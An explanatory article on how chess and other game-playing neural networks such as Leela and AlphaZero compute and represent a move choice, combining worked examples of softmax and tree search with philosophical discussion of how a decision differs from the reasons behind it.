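# How game-playing neural networks represent a choice of move, and how that choice differs from the reasons for it

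## How does a game-playing network turn a position into a move?

A game-playing neural network is a computer program that takes in a board position as a list of numbers and, through a long chain of simple arithmetic, returns a score for every legal move. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights used in that arithmetic, adjusting them over millions of positions until the outputs become useful. Researchers can read every number the network computes along the way, and can also change a number and let the rest of the calculation run from there. They therefore use networks that play chess, Go, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to study how a decision differs from the reasons that led to it, a question that is hard to settle in people.

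Older chess programs kept their considerations in plain view. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the 2016 version of Stockfish, then the world-champion engine, judged a position. It added up handcrafted terms for material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the like, each multiplied by a tuned weight, and combined this with a search through some 70 million positions a second. Their own program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, dropped the handcrafted terms. A single network computes

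$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here *s* is the position and *θ* is the set of weights. The output **p** is the policy, a probability for each legal move, and *v* is the value, an estimate of how the game will end (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). If AlphaZero takes king safety into account, that knowledge is encoded somewhere in the weights and the numbers they produce, without a label.

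### Squares, layers and activations

Much of the research on decisions inside chess networks uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of one of its networks, T82, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the same network. T82 is a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models. It has 15 layers and either 95 or 109 million weights, as the two papers give different figures. T82 treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, the unit into which a language model divides text.

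The network receives 112 numbers for each square. Twelve record which piece stands there (six kinds, one's own or the opponent's), and one marks whether the position is a repetition. The same thirteen are given for each of the seven preceding positions. Of the remaining eight, six record castling rights, the side to move and the fifty-move count, and two are constants left over from an older design. Another 64 numbers mark the squares that some piece could reach from this one in a single move, regardless of what is on the board. The network converts these 176 numbers into a list of 768 for each square.

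Those 64 lists form the residual stream. Each layer computes a correction from them and adds it, so the lists gradually change from a description of the board into a form from which the network can extract a move. Within each layer, attention first moves information between squares, and a feed-forward network then processes each square separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 1,024 and compressing them back to 768.

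Attention is the only stage at which one square can affect another. T82 has 24 attention heads in each layer. For each receiving square, a head computes 64 weights that add up to one and passes on a weighted average of information from all 64 squares. The weights depend partly on a comparison of the two squares' contents and partly on a module that takes in a summary of the whole board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a white rook on c1. The comparison favours important pieces anywhere on the board, the module favours squares a rook's move away, and the sum of the two picks out a pinned black knight on c5. Many heads in T82 follow the rules of movement closely enough that Jenner and colleagues could sort them by eye. They found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads out of 360.

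An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes for a given input. A single number out of the 768 rarely means anything a chess player would recognise, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that respond to one describable property of the position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted features from BT4, a later Leela network. BT4 also has 15 layers but, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), has 1,024 numbers per square and 32 heads in each layer.

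In the sample that Lin and colleagues checked, one feature in BT4's first layer was active only on squares that held an enemy knight. A feature some layers later marks enemy pieces that a pawn could capture, a description that fitted 97.0% of its activations. A feature in the last layer marks the square where the network's preferred move lands, and that description fitted 99.2%. The figure drops to about 65% for some tactical features, so the labels deserve a little caution. The network represents a possible reason for a move, such as a capturable piece, in the same way as the preference itself, as a direction in a list of numbers. Researchers need experiments to tell the two apart. They read activations with small trained models called probes, or alter them by patching, ablation and steering.

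### From activations to probabilities

After the last layer, T82 scores moves by pairs of squares. Write *h*ᵢ for the final activations on square *i*. Two small networks, *S* for "source" and *T* for "target", each turn such a list into another list of 768 numbers. The score of moving a piece from square *i* to square *j* is

$$\ell(i \to j) = S(h_i) \cdot T(h_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{768} S(h_i)_k \, T(h_j)_k$$

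This raw score is the move's logit. The formula yields 64 × 64 = 4,096 logits. Most are for illegal moves, and the network sets those to minus infinity. Castling counts as a king move of two squares. Pawn promotions need extra logits because the source and target squares do not determine which piece the pawn becomes.

Under this formula, a move's logit depends only on the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. A reason for or against the move can therefore affect the logit only through those squares. For example, if an enemy rook on the far side of the board guards the square where a queen would land, that can lower the queen move's score only if attention has carried the information to one of the two squares at an earlier layer. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that across 1,000 positions, the share of influence on BT4's top move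 located at the move's own two squares grows with layer depth.

To turn logits into probabilities the network applies a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

Take an invented position with three legal moves.

| Move | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66.5% |
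| Rook move | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24.5% |
| King move | 0.0 | 1.00 | 9.0% |

Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Raising the rook move's logit alone from 1.0 to 2.0 would cut the knight move's probability from 66.5% to 46.8%, even with the knight move's logit unchanged. A drop in a move's probability can therefore mean that the network lowered that move's logit or raised a rival's. Researchers often report effects as changes in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which keeps the scale comparable for likely and unlikely moves. For example, a fall of 1.88 in log odds takes a move from 50% to 13%. A fall in log odds can still come from a change in a rival's logit.

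T82 computes the value from the same final activations, but in different steps. It shrinks each square's list to 32 numbers, joins the 64 lists into one list of 2,048, and uses that to compute three logits, for a win, a draw and a loss. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and subtracting the probability of a loss from the probability of a win gives a single number like AlphaZero's *v*.

A program can also choose moves with the value output alone, by trying each legal move and keeping the one that leads to the best evaluation. Monroe and colleagues compared the two methods in one 191-million-weight Leela network. Playing the policy's top move solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while choosing by value solved 97.2% with about twenty times the computation. The same network therefore ranks moves in two ways, which sometimes disagree.

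### Search, and what the policy learns from it

In tournament play Leela and AlphaZero do not stop at one pass through the network. They run a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and consults the network about each new position it reaches. For every move *a* in a position of the tree, the search stores the policy's probability *P*ₐ, the number of visits so far *N*ₐ, and the average value *Q*ₐ of the positions it has examined beyond that move. Write *N* for the visits to all the moves in that position together. Each round starts from the present position and keeps following the move with the highest

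$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a}$$

until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it once. The new value then travels back up the path and enters the average at every step, with its sign reversed each time the turn changes sides. In the formula, *Q* rewards moves that have turned out well, while the other term rewards moves that the policy likes and the search has so far neglected; *c* sets the balance.

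In the three-move position, suppose that after 16 visits the knight move has 12 visits with an average of 0.10, the rook move has 3 with an average of 0.30, and the king move has 1 with an average of −0.20. With *c* = 2, the formula gives about 0.51 for the knight move, 0.79 for the rook move and 0.16 for the king move, so the search visits the rook move next.

When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits, even if another move has a higher average. At this point in the example, the rook move has the highest average, but that average rests on only three evaluations, any of which may be off. Silver and colleagues point out that a network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over a large subtree. If the rook move is better, its average will stay high and it will keep gaining visits until it overtakes the knight move. As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero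 for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the largest average values. A high visit count therefore reflects both a good average and plenty of evidence for it, although a strong prior from the policy can keep a mediocre move ahead in visits for a while.

The visit counts have a second use, as the policy's training target. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the conversion:

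$$\pi_a = \frac{N_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N_b^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature *τ* controls how sharply the distribution favours the leader. Say the search ends after 800 visits, AlphaZero's budget in training, with 600 for the rook move, 180 for the knight and 20 for the king. At *τ* = 1 the target is 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%; at *τ* = 0.5 the rook would get about 92%. AlphaZero's training adjusts the weights to reduce

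$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *z* is the final result of the game, the middle term penalises a policy that differs from the search's distribution, and the last term (with a *c* of its own) discourages large weights. The updated network guides the next searches, which supply new targets. T82 itself learned from games that an earlier Leela network had already played, but the policy's task was much the same: to predict in one pass where a search would end up.

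The target is a set of proportions, with no record of the lines the search examined or why the rook move did better than the knight move. So the policy learned indirectly whatever considerations it uses to predict those proportions.

### Three things called "the choice"

In the example, the policy's top move is the knight move, at 66.5%, but after 800 visits the search selects the rook move. In a match, the engine plays the search's move. In self-play training, it draws a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, to add variety. It would therefore play the king move, which neither the policy nor the search ranks first, one time in forty.

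Most experiments on Leela's internals run the network without search. Jenner and colleagues use the name "Leela" for the network alone, and in such work "Leela's choice" means the policy's top move. A bot running on a Leela policy without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best humans. In the full engine, the search can overrule the policy, so an explanation of the policy's top move does not necessarily explain the engine's move.

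The principal variation is the line of best moves for both sides from a given position. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third move of the variation and White's second.

### The models

AlphaZero and Leela learned through self-play, with no human games in the training data. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from a square and its neighbours and has no attention heads. Leela's older networks are also convolutional, but T82 and BT4 are transformers.

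Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, uses the same square-by-square design but learned from human blitz games on Lichess. Its input includes both players' ratings, and it predicts the move a person of that strength would play, with 57.1% accuracy. If most players at a given level would blunder in a position, the correct prediction is that blunder.

Move-sequence language models take as input the moves of a chess or Othello game, without the board, and predict the next move. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models can still learn to keep track of the position.

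The Sokoban agents push boxes onto marked squares in a small maze, one step at a time and without an opponent. Their networks are recurrent, which means they carry activations from one time step to the next, so a plan formed early in a puzzle can persist while the agent acts on it.

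## What would it take for a network to represent a decision?

A chess program can consistently favour a kind of move without representing that preference. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977), a review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. A designer of chess software had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, since an opponent who took it seriously could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett maintained that none of the program's many representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the story among the objections to Fodor's theory that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols.

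The same doubt applies to a neural network. When a policy gives a knight move a probability of 66.5%, as in the invented position above, the network's output favours that move. This doesn't establish that some activation inside the network represents the knight move as the favourite.

### How a queen comes out early

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) works through several mechanisms that could produce the behaviour Dennett's designer complained about, using an imaginary program called CHESS. He asks what the running system represents, which can differ from what its programmer wrote down.

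Suppose the program CHESS has a rule that, in certain circumstances, it should adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Those circumstances usually arise in the opening, when that piece is the queen. The running program therefore repeatedly forms the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, although the rule doesn't refer to queens. Cummins sets this case aside as boring, because the program then does contain the representation that Dennett said was missing. Researchers who study networks should hope to find this kind of representation, a pattern of activations that is computed anew for each position and stands for the move.

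The order in which a program does things can also carry information, which Cummins calls control-implicit information. A fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply needs no record that the power is fine, because it wouldn't have reached the capacitors otherwise. CHESS might consider its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and turn to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. If its test for an acceptable move rewards aggression, few opening moves will pass, and CHESS will turn to the queen far too soon. T82 can carry little information in this way, since all 15 layers run on every position. The search around it can carry more, because when it examines a position, each move on the path there had the highest combined score when the search followed it.

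Cummins's domain-implicit information depends on the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" can lead to his house without stating where it is, because the layout of the streets supplies the missing information. Likewise, CHESS might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. The queen then comes out early because of both the tactics and the opponents' replies. A researcher would find no goal about the queen in the program, and the same could be true of a network whose queen comes out early only against strong opposition.

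Finally, even if CHESS contains the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN, Cummins denies that it believes it should bring the queen out. It executes the rule much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. It does, however, represent where the pieces are and that the game has just begun. For knowledge or belief, Cummins requires at least a representation that exists in the running system, can serve as a premise in reasoning and can be revised in response to evidence. The instruction may be in a file on disk, but the computer's interpreter reads that file and CHESS does not. Similarly, the software that runs T82 reads its weights, while the network's only input is the board.

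Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, prefers to say that the program tacitly desires to have its queen out. By his definition, a system tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of producing that outcome and no internal state has the function of prompting the behaviour. His description assumes that someone designed CHESS to bring the queen out, but in Cummins's control-implicit version the early queen moves are an unwanted side effect. The definition would be hard for T82 to satisfy too, because a habit of early queen moves that arose as an error in predicting the search would have no such function.

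### Rules and the data they work on

Fodor (1987), in *Psychosemantics*, accepts Dennett's description of the program but denies that it counts against his theory. He argues that a computer's rules of operation need not appear as symbols inside it, and that some of them cannot. A machine with all its principles written in memory and none built into its hardware would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the principles chalked on it. But a computer must explicitly represent the data it computes over, which for CHESS are actual and possible positions. Fodor's motto is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", meaning that if a thought is a step in a mental process, something in the system must express its content.

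Whether the machine must represent the queen rule then depends on whether it consults the rule as a step in its operations. Fodor assumes that Dennett's program does not. The same question applies to a single decision. If a network first settles on the knight move and later layers use that result, the choice is one of the data and the network must represent it. If the knight move is simply the highest-ranked move when the calculation ends, the motto does not require the network to represent the choice. We cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these happens, because both networks play the knight move.

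Fodor had in mind symbols with a grammar, and the activations of a chess network do not obviously have one. A looser definition, which Chandler quotes from Dennett's later work, requires a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place, an interpretation of it, and a mechanism for reading it. A direction in the residual stream could qualify, as long as later layers respond to it.

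### What a log of a decision would contain

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes worked out from its internal state. In his short chess example, the system has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Chalmers intends these terms to cover systems without minds. On his account, even a thermostat plausibly represents one temperature and has another as its goal.

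As the example shows, a label such as "queen to f8" can mean several things. A network might represent the move as one to examine, as one that would win, or as the one to play, and finding an activation that corresponds to the move does not show which. A network's judgement of a position can even conflict with its preferred move. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes such a case from AlphaZero, in a game small enough for a computer to check every legal position. The policy picked a winning move while the value output predicted a loss from the same position. A log would have to record both a goal of making the move and a judgement that the game was lost.

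Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which can be activated but are usually inactive. In a neural network, he locates occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. Choosing the knight move now would be occurrent, while a tendency to bring the queen out early would be dispositional.

### Information, use and error

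Chalmers writes that most theories of what a state represents rely on information, use, or both. Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) turned these criteria into tests for language models, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates the tests. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information to perform its task. Harding also requires that the activations be able to misrepresent the property.

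The information test is much too easy to pass on its own. In the strict version that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) attributes to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, its probability is 1. Now take a network run without search. Its top move *M* is fixed by the input *X*, the position together with its recent history. Write *H*(*M*) for the uncertainty about the move before anyone has seen the input, and *I*(*M*; *X*) for the amount by which seeing the input reduces it. Then

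$$I(M;X) = H(M)$$

The input fully determines the network's choice, so it carries complete information about that choice before the first layer has computed anything. A layer's activations also carry complete information if different inputs always produce different activations there. Similarly, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence.

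A probe that predicts the final move from an early layer might itself be working out the move. Researchers usually restrict probes to simple calculations, such as weighted sums, so that success shows that the information is in an accessible form. Even then, the network may not use that information.

To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. If a pattern in layer 10 represents the knight move as the choice, replacing it with the pattern for the rook move should make the network play the rook move. This test is also too weak by itself, because the move can also change when researchers remove the network's record of a capturable piece, which is a reason for a move rather than the choice itself. To represent a decision, the same activations have to carry information about which move is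 favoured and affect the output in the way that information would predict.

A network would misrepresent the board if it registered a knight on c5 when the square was empty. It is less obvious how a decision could misrepresent anything, since a bad choice is still the network's choice. Fodor's distinction between beliefs, which are true or false, and desires, which are fulfilled or frustrated, suggests an answer. A middle layer could favour the knight move and later layers could then override it, so that the earlier preference was real but frustrated. T82's policy also predicts which move a search will play, so it can be wrong in the way a belief can, when the search plays a different move.

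Harding's third condition is contested. Chalmers thinks that it does little to determine what a state represents and works better as a check on theories of representation. *Representation in large language models* rejects it as a test, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. For decisions, the possibility of error is useful in practice even if it is not part of the definition, because an internal quantity that had to match the final output would be difficult to distinguish from it.

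### Does the network need to choose at all?

The final logits trivially pass the tests of information and use, because the highest logit identifies the policy's top move and changing the logits can change that move. Any network that outputs a move represents its decision in this sense. The interesting claim is that an earlier quantity encodes which option is favoured, and that the considerations for and against the moves affect the output through it. This earlier quantity is called a decision variable.

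A network can play well without representing a decision. In T82, each move's logit comes from the final activations on two squares, so a network of this design could compute each move's score from the merits of that move alone. In the invented position, no activation would then encode that the knight move's score of 2.0 was the highest, because the scores are compared only afterwards, in the softmax. If the rook move's score rose to 3.0, it would become the top move, but everything the network had computed about the knight move would stay the same.

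Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built chess players in which the comparison between moves happens even further from the network. Their main model takes a position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. It does this by assigning probabilities to 128 ranges between 0% and 100%. Ordinary code runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest estimate. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

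No single run of that network has to represent which move is best, though it could, because the position is part of the input and the network might compute the alternatives. A variant that Ruoss and colleagues also trained is even less likely to do so. Its input is only the position after a move, and it estimates the opponent's prospects. The surrounding code then picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Either network may well have to compare the opponent's replies to evaluate a position, but that is different from comparing the player's own possible moves.

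Training does not force the comparison into the network either. For the policy part of AlphaZero's training objective, the slope with respect to a move's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_a} = p_a - \pi_a$$

where *p*ₐ is the policy's probability and *π*ₐ is the search's share of visits. In the invented position, the knight move has 66.5% and a target of 22.5%, so training pushes its logit down; the rook move has 24.5% and a target of 75%, so training pushes its logit up. Each correction depends on all the logits, because the probabilities do. But this comparison takes place in the training procedure, and the weights that result may still score each move separately.

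A full engine contains an explicit decision variable in the search's table of visit counts. The counts are data in Fodor's sense, and the engine reads them to pick its move. They also record a provisional choice, which changed when the rook move overtook the knight move. The engine can do all this without the network containing anything similar.

Whether Leela's networks compare moves internally is therefore an empirical question. They could, since attention can carry information about one move to the squares of another. One BT4 feature offers some evidence that they do, because it is active almost only on the square where the preferred move lands. But a feature that responded only to very high scores would look much the same, because a move with a very high score is usually the preferred one. A researcher could test this by making a rival move better without changing how good the preferred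 move is. The feature should weaken if it encodes the outcome of a comparison, but not if it encodes the preferred move's own score.

### Scores, margins, choices and habits

Experiments said to find a decision can measure quite different things. A single move's score, or logit, does not show whether the network favours that move, because it matters only relative to the other moves' logits. A knight move with a logit of 2.0 ranks above a move with a logit of 1.0 but below one with a logit of 3.0.

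A margin is the difference between two scores, and it does show which of two moves is ahead:

$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The knight move's margin over the rook move is 1.0, so the knight move is *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely, whatever the king move's score. With 30 legal moves there are 435 pairs of moves, each with its own margin. If a weighted sum of a layer's activations gives each score, another weighted sum gives the difference between any two scores. A probe can therefore read a margin from the layer even if the network never computes it.

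Committing to a move takes more than giving it a positive margin. If only two moves were legal and the margin were 0.1, softmax would give them nearly even probabilities, 52.5% and 47.5%. Code that always plays the top move would still treat that margin like a margin of 3. For the network itself to commit, some activation would have to mark one move as chosen, and later layers would have to use that activation in much the same way whether the margin had been small or large. In T82, such a commitment could last for at most one pass, because no activations carry over to the next turn, whereas a recurrent Sokoban agent can keep one for many steps.

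Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to get its queen out early describes a lasting disposition, which appears as a pattern across many positions. The activations in any one position need not encode it. Counting queen moves in the first ten moves of a thousand games would show whether a network has this disposition. Adding a steering direction that makes queen moves more frequent would show how to change it, but the direction might work by raising each queen move's score a little. If so, the network would still contain nothing that means "get the queen out early".

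## Why does finding the decision not reveal the reasons?

Many sets of considerations can lead a network to the same move. A researcher who can read the margin between two moves in any position knows which one the network prefers, but the preference alone does not show which considerations produced it.

A made-up network with two possible moves, A and B, makes this concrete. It computes

$$d = 2F + M - 1.5K - 0.25$$

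and plays A if *d* is above 0. *F* is 1 if A forks two enemy pieces, meaning that it attacks both at once. *M* is 1 if A wins a pawn, and *K* is 1 if A exposes the network's own king. Each is otherwise 0. The result *d* is A's margin over B. The −0.25 is a bias term, a constant that the network adds in every position, and it gives B a small head start.

| What move A does | *d* | Move played | Probability of A |
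|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −0.25 | B | 44% |
| Exposes the king | −1.75 | B | 15% |
| Wins a pawn | 0.75 | A | 68% |
| Wins a pawn, exposes the king | −0.75 | B | 32% |
| Forks | 1.75 | A | 85% |
| Forks, exposes the king | 0.25 | A | 56% |
| Forks, wins a pawn | 2.75 | A | 94% |
| All three | 1.25 | A | 78% |

Five of the eight combinations lead to A, so knowing only that the network played A leaves five possibilities. In a real position with 30 legal moves, the choice can sort positions into at most 30 groups, while T82's final activations contain 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers.

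The exact margin is more informative than the choice. Every row of the table has a different *d*, so a researcher who knew the formula could work back from 1.25 to a fork, a pawn and an exposed king. But this depends on the weights. If exposing the king lowered *d* by 1.0 instead of 1.5, a fork alone and all three together would both give 1.75. Such coincidences become more common as a network uses more considerations, especially if some of them vary by degree.

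*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes the same situation in a program that decides college admissions. The program admits anyone who has passed the entrance exam and also has at least one of a previous application, work experience or high grades. Greg gets in because he passed the exam and has both applied before and worked. Susan, a first-time applicant who has never had a job, gets in because she passed the exam and has high grades. Darwiche and Hirth prove that the program must make the same decision in any two cases that share a set of facts sufficient to settle it. But the program can also make the same decision in two cases that share no such set, as it does for Greg and Susan.

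### When either reason would have been enough

Suppose A forks and also wins a pawn, with the king safe. The margin is 2.75. Without the fork it would be 0.75, and without the pawn 1.75. The network would still play A in either case, so neither advantage is individually necessary. The network switches to B only if both disappear, which leaves the margin at −0.25.

This is a case of overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the usual definition, which is that two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for the outcome. A common test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. When applied to the fork and the pawn separately, this test counts neither as a cause, although A would not have been ahead without at least one of them.

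Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that research on neural networks has inherited this problem, because most of its causal methods change one component and look for a change in the output. Measuring the margin instead of the move helps here, since removing the fork lowers *d* by 2 and removing the pawn lowers it by 1. It helps because the network adds its considerations together. A different network might count only the larger of the two advantages:

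$$d = \max(2F, M) - 1.5K - 0.25$$

This margin is 1.75 when both a fork and a pawn are available, and removing the pawn doesn't change it, because the pawn contributes only when the fork is absent. If the pawn had the same weight as the fork, removing either one alone would leave the margin unchanged. A researcher who tested them one at a time would then miss both reasons for the move.

Testing combinations avoids that mistake. Darwiche and Hirth define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision, whatever else changes. When A forks, wins a pawn and leaves the king safe, the decision has two sufficient reasons, the fork alone and the pawn together with the king's safety. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) adds necessary reasons, conditions that must hold for the decision to stay the same. In this position, A must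 either fork or win a pawn, and it must either fork or leave the king safe. The network therefore switches to B if A no longer forks and either wins no pawn or leaves the king exposed.

These definitions depend only on which inputs lead to which decisions. The adding network and the network that takes the larger advantage play the same move in all eight positions, so they have the same sufficient and necessary reasons. Yet when both advantages are present, the pawn raises the margin only in the adding network. A researcher has to examine how the network computes *d* to learn whether the pawn contributed.

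### What the margin can and cannot explain

To predict the move, a researcher needs only *d*. Knowing that the margin came from a fork would not improve the prediction.

Predicting what the network will do after the position changes requires *F*, *M* and *K*, along with their weights. Suppose that in one position A only wins a pawn, with a margin of 0.75, and in another A forks but exposes the king, with a margin of 0.25. If the opponent defends so that A can no longer win a pawn, the margin in the first position falls to −0.25 and the network switches to B. In the second position, the margin stays at 0.25 and the network still chooses A. The choice with the smaller margin was more secure against this defence, but a researcher could not have learned that from *d* alone.

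Explaining why the network chose A rather than B is different again. So far, B has had no forks, pawns or king troubles of its own. If the network scores both moves by the same formula, apart from the constant, the margin becomes

$$d = 2(F_A - F_B) + (M_A - M_B) - 1.5(K_A - K_B) - 0.25$$

Suppose that both moves fork and only A wins a pawn. The forks' contributions to the two scores cancel, leaving a margin of 0.75. The fork is a large part of A's score, but the pawn explains why the network prefers A to B, since B also forks. The fork would be most of the explanation for preferring A to a quiet third move that neither forks nor wins a pawn. The explanation therefore depends on which move A is compared with, even though the network, the position and A's score are the same.

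*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the related point that explaining behaviour through an agent's intentions assumes the agent has several options, evaluates them against a goal, and chooses on that basis. An account that mentions only A's merits leaves out the evaluation of the other options.

### Having a reason and acting on it

A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason they did it. Davidson's 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), shaped how philosophers discuss this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning and has two reasons to do so: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may recognise both reasons but act on only one.

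The same is true of the pawn in the network that counts only the larger advantage. When A also forks, the network represents the pawn, which would count in A's favour on its own, and plays A. But the pawn has no effect on the margin. Someone who read *M* from the activations and then saw the network play A might well wrongly report that it played A to win the pawn.

Davidson concluded that the missing element is causal, so that people act for a reason only if the reason causes the action. According to Capraru's *Why are people often rational?*, most philosophers have since agreed, though Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have offered accounts without causation. Capraru defends the causal view differently, arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. A similar argument could show that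 a network which regularly plays forks is sensitive to forks, but not that the fork, rather than the pawn, was responsible for its move in a particular position.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that Davidson's argument needs the idea that some reasons motivate more strongly than others, and that his opponents can use this idea too. It is hard to say what the strength of a person's reason consists in, but in the toy networks it is part of the formula. The fork has a weight of 2 and the pawn has a weight of 1, and the network either adds them or takes the larger. The causal view is easier to defend for such a network than for a person, because we can inspect the step that a philosopher has to postulate in people.

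A consideration against a move can also influence the decision without changing which move the network plays. If move A creates a fork but also exposes the king, the network still plays A, but with a margin of 0.25 instead of 1.75. The exposed king reduced the margin, but it is not why the network played A.

### Justifying, motivating and explaining

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate it and reasons that explain it. In its example from Shakespeare's *Othello*, Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello to kill her. Even if infidelity could justify murder, it could not justify this one, because she has been faithful. The fact that Othello *believes* she has been unfaithful explains the killing.

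A chess network can make an error of the same form. Suppose that *F* is 1 because the network has registered a fork, but one of the attacked pieces can capture the attacker. Then there is no real fork to justify the move. The supposed fork still serves as a motivating reason, and the explanation is that *F* was 1 and had a weight of 2. A chess teacher who asks for the reason behind a move may want to know whether the move was sound, while a researcher usually wants to know what influenced the network. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of whether explanations of AI systems should follow the model of motivating or explanatory reasons. In this example, an explanation modeled on motivating reasons would mention a fork that does not exist, while one modeled on explanatory reasons would mention the network's representation of a fork.

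The kind of thought log Chalmers proposes could list the judgement that a queen move will win, followed by the goal of making that move. But the entries would be the same if the goal had come from a habit of moving the queen rather than from the judgement. He describes two extensions that would record more. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. Mechanism logging would record the internal machinery responsible for each attitude.

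For the adding network, a log of the decision contains only the choice of A. A reason log links that choice to the fork and the pawn. A mechanism log gives the weights and, in a full-sized network, would also identify the attention heads and layers that detected the fork. Finding the reasons and finding the mechanism are separate tasks. A researcher might establish that the fork mattered without knowing how the network detected it, or find the parts of the network that detect forks without knowing whether they affected this move. Chalmers expects reason logs to be more useful to ordinary people and mechanism logs to scientists.

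Causal links in a log do not always combine into longer chains. In an example Mueller repeats from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Mueller expects such broken chains to be common in neural networks. A component can also help to form a reason yet have little measurable effect on the output. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, previous researchers had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but no sign of where it came from. Mueller traced what activated the feature, instead of what changed the model's output, and found features earlier in the network for specific numbers and for increasing sequences.

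### Are the reasons simply the causes?

One could object that this distinction makes sense for people but not for networks. Mueller describes a neural network as a complete causal graph, which fully explains how any input becomes an output. If a researcher has traced every cause of the move, there seem to be no separate reasons left to find.

Not all causes are reasons, even if reasons are causes, as Davidson would agree. The bias term is a cause that is hard to count as a reason. When A does not fork, win a pawn or expose the king, *d* is −0.25 and the network plays B. The bias alone determines this choice, but it has no connection to anything on the board that makes B better. Davidson held that we cannot explain an action just by saying that it appealed to the person, and must also say what about it appealed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Warren Quinn's example of a man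 who has a brute disposition to turn on a radio and does so without seeing any point in it. The disposition causes the action, but he does not seem to act for a reason.

For Davidson, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. The fork fits this pattern fairly well, because the weight of 2 favours moves that fork and *F* = 1 represents A as such a move. The bias provides a preference for B but nothing that corresponds to the belief.

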